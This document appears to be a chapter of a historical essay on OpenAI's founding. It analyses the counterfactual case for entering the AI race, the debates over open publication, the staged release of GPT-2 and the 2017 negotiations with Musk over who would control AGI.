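| Announcement, 11 December | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" | Only the word "evenly" | The word "safely" |
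| OpenAI's website now | "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" | Only the word "evenly" | Nothing |

Both drafts treat concentration of power as the danger and wide distribution as the remedy. Neither allows that spreading a powerful technology might itself be dangerous. Somebody added that qualification in the last three days before the launch, by putting "safely" at the end of the sentence. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the whole text with that addition on the Future of Life Institute's website on launch day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording a day later.

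The word "safely" has since disappeared from the announcement. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) still carries the original date, but the sentence that contained the word ends at "possible". An editor may only have been tidying up a clumsy phrase. But "safely" was the announcement's only word about safety, so the current version contains neither "safe" nor "safety".

The rest of the text is milder than what Altman and Musk had been saying in public. One sentence says it is hard to imagine how much human-level AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly", but extinction isn't mentioned. This is weak evidence that the founders had become less afraid, because they were trying to recruit from a profession in which many people found talk of extinction silly. A few weeks earlier, in a private email listed by The Verge, Musk had called AI "potentially the biggest near-term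 existential threat". He wrote that if he really believed this, "action should follow belief", and he would have to admit publicly that he was involved.

Musk's principle is hard to fault, but it doesn't determine which action to take. Someone who believes that AI threatens human existence might fund safety research, as Musk had done in January, or lobby a president, which he says he also did. Deciding to build AI because of that belief requires a further argument.

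### The counterfactual argument

Nobody set out that argument in full in the 2015 emails. It is the counterfactual argument, a version of which Legg had made around 2008, and it needs three premises:

1. Inevitability. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not the new laboratory exists.
2. A safer builder. Catastrophe is less likely if the new laboratory gets there first than if its rival does.
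3. Little added racing. The new competitor does not make everyone hurry so much that the extra danger cancels the benefit.

Altman stated the first premise in May and implied the second. The third is missing from the compilation's emails of that year.

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose that catastrophe is 20% likely if the rival is first and 10% likely if the new laboratory is, and that entering the field gives the new laboratory a 30% chance of being first. If it stays out, the risk is 20%. If it enters, the risk is

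0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 3% + 14% = 17%.

Entering therefore reduces the risk by 3 percentage points, as long as it changes nothing else. But if the competition leads both laboratories to skip some of their tests, and this adds 4 points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21%, compared with 20% if the new laboratory had stayed out. Entry increases the overall risk whenever the added competition raises it by more than 3 points.

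In general, the benefit is the new laboratory's chance of being first multiplied by the difference between the two builders' risks. A founder can easily overestimate this benefit by imagining only the case where the laboratory wins and the risk falls from 20% to 10%. In this example, the laboratory loses seven times out of ten, and its only effect in those cases is to intensify the race.

### Was AI inevitable?

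Altman asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, but his and Musk's decision depended on how soon AI would arrive without them and who would build it. If staying out would have delayed AI by five years, safety researchers could have used that time, even if nobody could stop AI altogether.

The best reason for his pessimism, which he didn't give in the email, is that many companies and countries could do this work and expected to profit from it. Stopping them all would have required an agreement among rivals, and nobody knew how to reach one. But the founders had hardly tried. On the published evidence, their only efforts in 2015 to have governments restrain AI were a conversation with Obama and a letter that they postponed.

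Even a modest chance of stopping AI would weaken the case for entering. Suppose, in the invented example, that there is a 15% chance that nobody builds advanced AI if the new laboratory stays out, and no such chance if it enters. The risk is then 17% either way, and entry gains nothing. So the argument depends on something close to Altman's "almost definitely". Musk's complaint dropped the word "anyway" when it quoted "If it's going to happen anyway" from the email, although Internal Tech Emails includes the word in a transcription from the court file. The word matters because it expresses Altman's claim that AI would come regardless of what he did.

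The rapid progress since 2015 can't settle whether he was right, because OpenAI produced a good deal of it. Every group that starts building because it thinks others will build anyway also gives the next group more reason to think so.

### Was the new laboratory safer than Google?

The founders had two complaints about Google, one about power and the other about carelessness, matching the two meanings of safety. In November, Musk proposed the name "Freemind" as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. In an interview that a reader quotes in the comments on *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk recalls thinking that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wasn't taking AI safety seriously enough and wanted to create something like a "digital God".

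A commenter there suspects that if Musk hadn't had this story about Page, he would have found some other plausible criticism of his competitors. Whether or not that is fair to Musk, people about to compete with a company are poorly placed to judge how dangerous it is, and the argument depends on that judgement. If the rival's risk in the invented example were really 12% and not 20%, the benefit of entry would shrink from 3 points to 0.6.

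DeepMind was also hard to describe as a careless rival. Legg had ranked AI as his top risk for the century, and DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google agree to an ethics board. On paper, this was at least as strong a safeguard as OpenAI had when its bylaws took effect. OpenAI's founders had a stronger case against Google, a public company with shareholders, than against the researchers whose company it had bought.

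OpenAI's clearest advantage was that it was a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* treats the founding as an attempt to solve the problem of profit-driven AGI development, and quotes Altman's May email in support. The email objects to Google without mentioning profit, but the announcement supports this reading, because it promises an institution that can "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Not needing to make money removes one temptation to release a system too early, but it doesn't help anyone give a machine the right goals. For that, the founders were relying on their good intentions and on research they hadn't yet begun.

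### Did OpenAI speed up the race?

The strongest objection to the founders is that their entry sped up the race. They had evidence of this before they announced the laboratory. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to kill it, and had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", the field's main conference. Altman asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI gave each member of the founding team another $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore other offers.

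Musk had already persuaded the founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of the $100 million they had planned. He thought the smaller figure would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The announcement said that OpenAI would spend only a "tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. According to his own lawyers, Musk gave a little over $44 million in cash in the first five years. Rivals who believed the $1 billion figure would have greatly overestimated OpenAI's funding.

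A bidding war for researchers need not make AI more dangerous, because moving someone from Google to OpenAI leaves the number of AI researchers unchanged and both laboratories can still be careful. But high pay attracts new people to a field, and OpenAI's leaders were soon asking for speed as well. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". He wanted a significant result within six to nine months "to show that we are for real". Sutskever answered that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that "powerful ideas are produced by top people". If he was right, gathering those people and hurrying them would bring AI closer.

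The founders could reply, in part, that OpenAI was tiny. On launch day Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". A laboratory that small could hardly have forced Google to hurry, at least at first, but it could hardly have beaten Google either. If the new laboratory's chance of being first is 3% instead of 30%, the benefit in the invented example falls to 0.3 points, and very little extra racing would cancel it. As OpenAI became more likely to win, everyone else also had more reason to speed up.

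Brockman's hope for a neutral, collaborative laboratory offers a better defence. If OpenAI could persuade the whole field to care more about safety, it might reduce the risk even if somebody else won, which the simple calculation leaves out. In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman later argued for dealing with AGI's risks before anyone creates it, because powerful systems are hard to change once people use them, as engineers found when they tried to add security to the Internet. That is a good argument for doing safety research soon, but it supports building AGI only if the research needs the most advanced systems, as Legg had believed, or if nobody listens to people who aren't building them.

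Neither defence explains why the extra racing would be small, and this was the weakest part of the case for founding OpenAI. The emails show the founders estimating how fast DeepMind was moving and how much it could pay, but they do not show anyone asking how DeepMind would react to a competitor whose stated aim was to build advanced AI first. When Karpathy warned in January 2018 that OpenAI "might in fact be making things worse", he was worried about losing, because Google could copy OpenAI's published research for free and pull further ahead.

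Musk, at least, knew the plan might backfire. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. In the email, which The Verge quotes, he wrote that the nonprofit was trying to build AGI safely and that he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions". Huang promised that OpenAI would get one of the first.

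## Publishing or withholding dangerous research, from 2016

OpenAI's founders first presented openness as a way of making AI safer. In December 2015 Altman and Musk explained the idea to the journalist Steven Levy, and Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reproduces part of the interview. Musk said people disagreed about whether it was better to have many AIs or a few, but "we think probably many is good". Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a Dr. Evil who used its work. Altman replied that most people are good and can contain the bad ones together, and he expected "many, many AIs" to do the same. He worried about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

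For this to work, the AIs must be roughly equal in power, their owners must be able to control them, and defence must be about as easy as attack. Altman's comparison with human society assumes all three. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes how the last condition could fail. If anyone can cheaply engineer a microbe that wrecks the natural environment, and protection against it is extremely expensive, every additional group with the technology makes disaster more likely, even if most of them are decent.

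### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published his essay six days after OpenAI's launch. He thought the founders were worrying about the wrong threat, because anyone who could reliably use a superhuman AI, even a villain like Dr. Evil, would already have solved the hardest problem, which was controlling it.

He imagined a race between two other builders. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he will test his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Testing is slow, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and the best hope is that the most talented researchers all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries as he makes them, Dr. Amoral can use them to switch on a machine while Dr. Good is still testing, and the most careless person able to build one sets the pace for everyone.

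The argument has two premises. The first is a hard takeoff, and Alexander's main evidence for it was evolution. Getting from cows to hominids with spears took about 20 million years, but getting from spears to nuclear weapons took only tens of thousands. He concluded that most of the differences in intelligence that matter in practice lie within a narrow range, which a machine might cross very quickly. If so, there would be no period in which many balanced AIs could police one another. The second premise is that control is difficult, so testing a machine as clever as a cow would teach researchers little about how it would behave once it was cleverer than people. Alexander accepted that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would do some good by preventing a monopoly.

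His evidence for the first premise is weaker than it looks. The people who made spears tens of thousands of years ago had much the same brains as the people who built the bomb, so the speed of progress from one to the other came mostly from accumulated knowledge. He also dismissed concentration of power rather quickly, relying on the US government to break up any company that became too strong.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion without assuming a hard takeoff. He argued that competitors will finish closer together if everyone has the same algorithms. Suppose a finished system needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead must either skip it or let a less careful rival overtake it. The same applies if the safe version runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

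Bostrom also challenged the founders' hope for many AIs. He argued that systems built from the same published code might all have the same flaw, and that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. Publishing algorithms would also not distribute power evenly, because computing power would then matter more, and the rich have most of it. This point was awkward for OpenAI, which was worried about Google. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later released, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, compared with OpenAI's 600.

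The need for hardware can also be an argument for openness. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who was campaigning for transparency, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016). He discussed the scale of computing that the first human-level AI would need, and said he wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale projects. If such a machine needs enormous computers, a careless amateur can't build one from published plans, but a careless company or government still can, a danger Sutskever had already identified in private.

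### The emails of 2 January 2016

On 2 January 2016, Hassabis emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to raise a concern about OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, in which Hassabis said he had noticed Musk, Altman and their colleagues "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI". He presumed Musk realised this was not "some sort of panacea" for the safety problem. He wrote that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay for the more obvious arguments, said there were other important considerations, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

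Hassabis had a reason to discourage OpenAI from publishing freely, because that freedom helped it attract researchers, but DeepMind also stood to benefit from any results that OpenAI gave away. In any case, he was asking for an answer to an argument that somebody else had made in public.

Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman about six minutes after it arrived, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later. He fairly summarised Alexander's argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware". He didn't dispute either premise or mention the idea that many AIs would restrain one another. He proposed that OpenAI become "less open" as it approached its goal. He took "Open" to mean that everyone would share in the "fruits of AI after its built",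 and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, about an hour after the exchange began. OpenAI later used the reply against him in the lawsuit.

Sutskever's plan is reasonable if OpenAI can tell when it is getting close. But a hard takeoff would give it the least warning, and his email doesn't mention any result or capability that should make OpenAI stop publishing. OpenAI also couldn't take back what it had already published, so if the AI of 2016 were only a few ideas away from something dangerous, Dr. Amoral would need only those few.

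His definition of "open" also changed what the public would get. Sharing the science would let people build their own systems and check OpenAI's claims, whereas sharing only the fruits of AI would leave them dependent on whoever holds the science. The plan reduced the danger of losing control of AI by accepting more concentration of power, the danger Musk and Altman had told Levy they most wanted to avoid. Nobody in the exchange mentions this tradeoff, and the compilation contains no reply to Hassabis.

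### Public and private reasons for openness

Well before Hassabis wrote, the founders expected to keep some work secret. In the June 2015 plan, Altman told Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and in November he proposed requiring the board's consent for dangerous releases. Contrary to these plans, he told Levy in December, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." OpenAI was more careful in its launch announcement, which only "strongly encouraged" researchers to publish and promised to share "our patents (if any)".

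Brockman came closest to correcting the impression. In March 2016 a fact checker at Wired magazine asked him whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. He drafted an answer and sent it to Musk for approval. He wrote that giving away research was the best approach for now, but that in the longer term "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away "all the benefits" of its research.

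The fact checker had also asked whether OpenAI thought that giving the most sophisticated AI to as many people as possible was humanity's best protection against a dangerous private one. Brockman repeated that many agents of similar ability "could keep any one bad actor in check", but wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied, "Sounds good." Brockman did not explain how many similar agents would exist if OpenAI kept its most powerful technology to itself. Wired reported in April that OpenAI might not open-source everything it made, though it meant to share most of its research eventually.

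Musk was less careful than Brockman. In April 2016 the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd wanted his reaction to Zuckerberg calling his fears "hysterical". Musk wrote that any powerful technology is "a double-edged sword", and that Microsoft's recent chatbot showed how quickly AI could "turn incredibly negative". He thought it wise to be cautious and to make sure that no single company or person controlled AI's power, and said this was "why we created OpenAI".

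The chatbot, Tay, is a poor example for this argument. Microsoft had put it on Twitter, where users got it to post racist abuse within a day, and Microsoft took it down. Wide access, rather than monopoly, caused the failure, and Microsoft could end it quickly because it still controlled the program. Musk treated caution and wide distribution as one policy, although his exchange with Sutskever in January had been about a conflict between the two goals.

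By about 2017, OpenAI had stated its position more clearly on its mission page. It would "not keep information private for private benefit", but in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Open Philanthropy (2017), a charitable funder that gave OpenAI $30 million that March, wrote that it had disagreed with the launch message about distributing AI broadly, because institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure, but that it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. Its account of the change fits the mission page, though it was not a neutral observer, since its director, Karnofsky, shared a house with Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

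OpenAI did not hide the possibility of withholding research for long. Its public and private statements differed more over why it published at all. Brockman said publicly that sharing was best for the world, while Sutskever privately gave recruitment as the reason. Both could be true, and Bostrom observed that a laboratory that wants to hire the best researchers has a reason to be open apart from any altruism. But a laboratory that publishes mainly to recruit may well stop when it has other ways to attract people, whether or not its research has become more dangerous.

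### GPT-2, released in four stages

OpenAI first withheld a prominent model over safety concerns in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, in this case from eight million web pages. It could continue almost any opening that a user gave it, and on familiar subjects it produced something reasonable about half the time. In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the authors, who included Amodei and Sutskever, listed the uses they feared:

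- misleading news articles
- impersonation of people online
- abusive or fake posts on social media
- spam and phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money

These are all forms of misuse by people. The post doesn't mention a hard takeoff or loss of control, which had been the reasons for secrecy in 2016. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full model, its training data and the training code. It cited the forecast in its 2018 Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI was "not sure" that it had made the right decision. It knew that other groups could reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications.

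In May, OpenAI turned this into what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions with time between them to study the effects. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from the larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters (numbers set by training) | Share of full size | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
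| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The last doubling in size added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. This is a sensible way to judge the final step, but it doesn't show that the earlier steps were safe. In another Cornell experiment, which OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

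OpenAI also found that machine-written text was hard to detect. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this far from enough, since a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written, and that the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five of every six posts it flags will be human-written.

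By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat, and successful fakes are hard to notice. The delay was also much less useful by then, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. OpenAI still completed the staged release, to give other developers a full example to learn from.

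### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many researchers thought the danger was a pretext. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created a widely used AI programming library, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Outsiders also couldn't fully check OpenAI's results without the model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that OpenAI had given journalists early access under an embargo, but no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The digital-rights group EFF said one of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

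OpenAI did want attention. Its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and a month later it unveiled the capped-profit company through which it would raise money from investors. But GPT-2 was a real advance. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a model's output in late 2016 for one plausible sentence, and being shocked by GPT-2's coherent story about unicorns. OpenAI also kept working on the release for nine months, with four outside research groups, long after the headlines had faded. That much work suggests the release was more than a stunt, although the embargo was a bad way to calm people down.

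Those who wanted an immediate release often compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made it easy to fake pictures without destroying society. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Five years later Jack Clark, who had worked on the announcement and since moved to Anthropic, wrote that one can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes Clark's essay and adds that anyone could by then train a model of that class for about $20. Clark's reading seems right, because the tools for mass-producing fake text did arrive, but GPT-2 was too unreliable to be the one that mattered.

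In 2025, OpenAI gave a different explanation for its caution over GPT-2. In a post reported by Fortune (2025), it treated that caution as excessive and attributed it to a belief that AGI would appear in a sudden jump. On that view, people have to practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and co-wrote the 2019 announcement, accused the company of rewriting its history. The announcement supports Brundage, because in it OpenAI justified its decision to withhold the full model by citing the spam and fake news that GPT-2 itself might produce.

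### GPT-4 and the return of open weights

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing its main language models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify them. It described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in 2020 but sold access through an interface that let customers send in text and receive the model's answer. The meaning of "staged release" also changed, and the term now usually means offering access to a few users first and fixing the problems they find, according to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A developer that offers access without publishing the weights can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, and can also charge for every use.

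When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped publishing much of the science as well. Its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for now and that safety would become more important later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past, although in January 2016 he had called sharing "definitely the right strategy" for the early years.

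OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. Altman had written in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model. OpenAI postponed the release to do more safety tests. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI classed as high risk. In 2026 OpenAI still offered its strongest models only through its own services.

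### Safety and trade secrets

There is a good case that OpenAI's secrecy served safety. The founders discussed withholding dangerous work before they had a laboratory or a product, and OpenAI held back GPT-2 before it had customers. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, but a model withheld by mistake can still be released a few months later. Alexander had hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would have a process for deciding what not to share too quickly, and GPT-2's staged release was a serious attempt at one.

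The argument that OpenAI had commercial motives for publishing or withholding research rests on timing and on its own words. It shared its research when it needed recruits, stopped when it had something to sell, and published weights again when rivals' open models were winning over developers. It also named competition as a reason for withholding GPT-4's details, which is hard to reconcile with the promise on its mission page not to keep information private "for private benefit". In his first lawsuit, Musk called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Other critics have made the charge more generally, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes one who thinks some large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to avoid competing with open source.

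The commercial explanation fits GPT-4 better than GPT-2. OpenAI's reasoning about risk had also changed in a way that should have made it more open. Sutskever's 2016 argument for secrecy depended on a hard takeoff, but by 2025 OpenAI said it expected gradual progress, and even Alexander thought openness would help in that case. Misuse is still a danger when progress is gradual, which gives OpenAI a reason to guard its most capable models. But knowing how many parameters GPT-4 has can help a competitor plan its own model, while it is of very little use to a spammer.

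OpenAI could answer that helping a competitor is dangerous, since Bostrom had shown how a closer race leaves less time for safety work. But this argument could justify any trade secret, because a company can nearly always describe its rivals as less careful than itself. A better test is what a company shares with people who aren't trying to compete with it. A post on the Future of Life Institute's website separates technical information, such as code and research papers, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and Bostrom favoured letting outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. OpenAI has done some of this. It said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give more technical details to outside advisers, and in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment blog, its researchers promised to share safety work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published".

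## Who should control advanced AI: the 2017 and 2018 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much OpenAI needed computing power. In February 2016 he had told Musk that progress came from powerful ideas and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". In June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from "the ability to run big experiments quickly", which takes a lot of expensive hardware. The founders needed money to pay for it, and their search for funding turned into an argument about who would control AGI.

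### Why computing costs pointed to a company

In emails reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever explained what had changed. A rich laboratory could always run more experiments than a university, but it couldn't finish one large experiment any faster. Engineers then learned to split a single experiment across hundreds of GPUs (graphics processors), so a laboratory could run one 100 times as large in about the same time. Sutskever thought a laboratory now needed a cluster at least 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete. OpenAI had seen the effect in Dota 2, a competitive video game, where its program kept improving as it got more computing power.

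On 12 July he gave Musk and Brockman a more general theory, that the speed of hardware limits what AI researchers can discover. AI breakthroughs, he argued, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers can't keep it all in their heads, and if it takes less time, they build a bigger model. He wrote that OpenAI still lacked several key ideas, but that with enough hardware "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power for AGI, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years.

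The history he relied on was short, and it can't show that enough hardware guarantees the right algorithm. But he was right that costs would rise. OpenAI (2025) says in its counterclaims against Musk that GPT-3 needed more than 17,000 times the computing power GPT-1 had needed two years earlier.

Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He put the cost over the next year at no more than $12 million for equipment, plus $5 million to $6 million to run it. Donations could almost have covered that, since Musk was giving $5 million a quarter. But spending would have to grow exponentially, and Sutskever estimated that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". If spending started at $18 million and tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the total would pass $10 billion in the seventh year.

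That was ten times the sum OpenAI had announced at its launch, and Musk had given about $38 million by then. Investors may provide money on that scale if they expect a return, but a charity has no shares to sell them. Brockman tried to raise money that winter and told Musk there was "appetite for donations" and "very large appetite for investments".

Chips were another reason to form a company. The founders were discussing a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing very fast AI chips, whose owners would presumably have wanted shares in return. Sutskever wanted exclusive access to the chips because it would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". OpenAI had promised to spread AI widely, but it was now planning to keep the best hardware from everyone else. Sutskever listed four things that OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", none of them safety research: the best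 results each year, the larger cluster, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

OpenAI needed billions of dollars as much because it wanted to build AGI first as because hardware was expensive. To be first, it had to match Google's spending. A laboratory that only studied how to make AI safe could have run on donations for years.

Musk also had doubts about the nonprofit. In December 2016, according to The Verge, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI's nonprofit form "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, writing that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, but neither man explained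 how becoming a company would stop anyone from stealing OpenAI's research. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat one of the world's best players in one-on-one Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

### The terms

On 28 August Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They could accept him having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Their one non-negotiable demand was "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". Power over the company had to be distributed after the first two or three years, regardless of what happened to them or Altman. They also wanted some way to overrule Musk during those years if everyone else disagreed with him.

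Letting Musk alone run the company for three years was less reckless than it sounds, because Sutskever forecast that AGI was at least six years away and Musk's control would end well before then. But this depended on the forecast being right, and on an agreement that Musk couldn't later escape.

Musk answered Zilis seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company." He was also putting financial pressure on OpenAI. Late that month Birchall told Musk he had withheld the usual $5 million donation, and Musk told him to keep withholding it. OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs in the meantime.

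The talks continued anyway. According to the disputed text message of 4 September, Musk wanted a share of between 50% and 60%. In the same exchange, Zilis asked what power the shares would carry if the board made all the decisions. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so a majority owner can choose the whole board. The founders were discussing fixed seats instead, which would have given Musk's majority a claim on profits but not votes, at least until the company adopted an ordinary board. Nobody in the exchange knew whether or when that would happen.

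Brockman and Sutskever then included Musk's majority in their own proposal. The Verge describes a table of shareholdings, which Birchall credited to them, that gave Musk 51.20% and the other three founders 11.01% each. When they sent Musk a table to approve, he replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." He may have been objecting to the size of their stakes. Zilis had thought they would settle for slightly more than a tenth of Musk's holding, but 11.01% is more than a fifth of 51.20%.

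The founders settled the makeup of the board separately. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. With three votes out of six, Musk could have blocked any decision but not made one alone. On 13 September Musk asked for a fourth seat, which would have given him a majority. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He said the board would grow to 12 members, or to about 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

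| Members of the board | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes | Musk and the three other founders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 44% |

Four seats out of 16 is the 25% that Musk called his "min comfort level". The four founders together would have seven of the 16 votes and could lose. Musk accepted this, writing that if everyone else they had asked to join was against them, "we should probably lose".

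The plan's weakness was its rule that all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new one. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four directors could therefore block an eighth, and Musk could keep his majority for as long as he liked. The other founders could also block new directors, but they had no reason to keep the board small. Musk's offer to give up control was probably sincere when he made it, but it wasn't the guarantee that Brockman and Sutskever had asked for in August.

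Two days later Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation that was to be OpenAI's new form. Musk had texted that there was "no word from Sam Altman" yet.

### The email of 20 September

On 20 September, when they were close to a final commitment, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept quiet about several concerns for fear of losing the other two as partners. They also wrote that they had been "careless in our thinking about the implications of control for the world", because taking their own success seriously had seemed arrogant.

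They wrote to Musk that the current plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but his behaviour in the talks suggested otherwise. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because a company on track to build AGI would matter far more than any individual, and two founders leaving would not stop it.

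They then applied Musk's own argument to him. OpenAI existed partly because he feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared that fear. They therefore objected to any arrangement in which, as they told Musk, "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Even if Musk was sincere and no worse a man than Hassabis, they needed only to show that intentions can change and that another structure was possible. This is the best reasoning about power in the founders' correspondence, although they didn't say what the other structure would be.

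Brockman and Sutskever's argument also has a gap, because it assumes that a dictator could make an AGI obey. By "AGI control" they meant control by one person rather than another. They do not mention the possibility that nobody could control an AGI, although it was half of what the founders meant by safety.

Their questions to Altman were more personal. They wrote that they hadn't been able to trust his judgement fully, "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function measures how far a system is from what its designers want, so they were asking what Altman really wanted. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it fitted in with his political aims. They also credited him with resisting Musk, writing that he had "stood his ground" over long-term control of AGI when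 they were ready to ignore the issue. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with their doubts about Altman and left out the credit they gave him.

Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They hadn't pressed Musk on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

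The two founders' admission is strong evidence because people rarely write such things to the men they are bargaining with, and it did not help them. It also shows how quickly a financial stake can affect judgement. In June 2015 Altman had wanted to keep researchers' gains separate from what they built to avoid this conflict. Two years later, the two founders had noticed it in themselves before the company had issued any shares.

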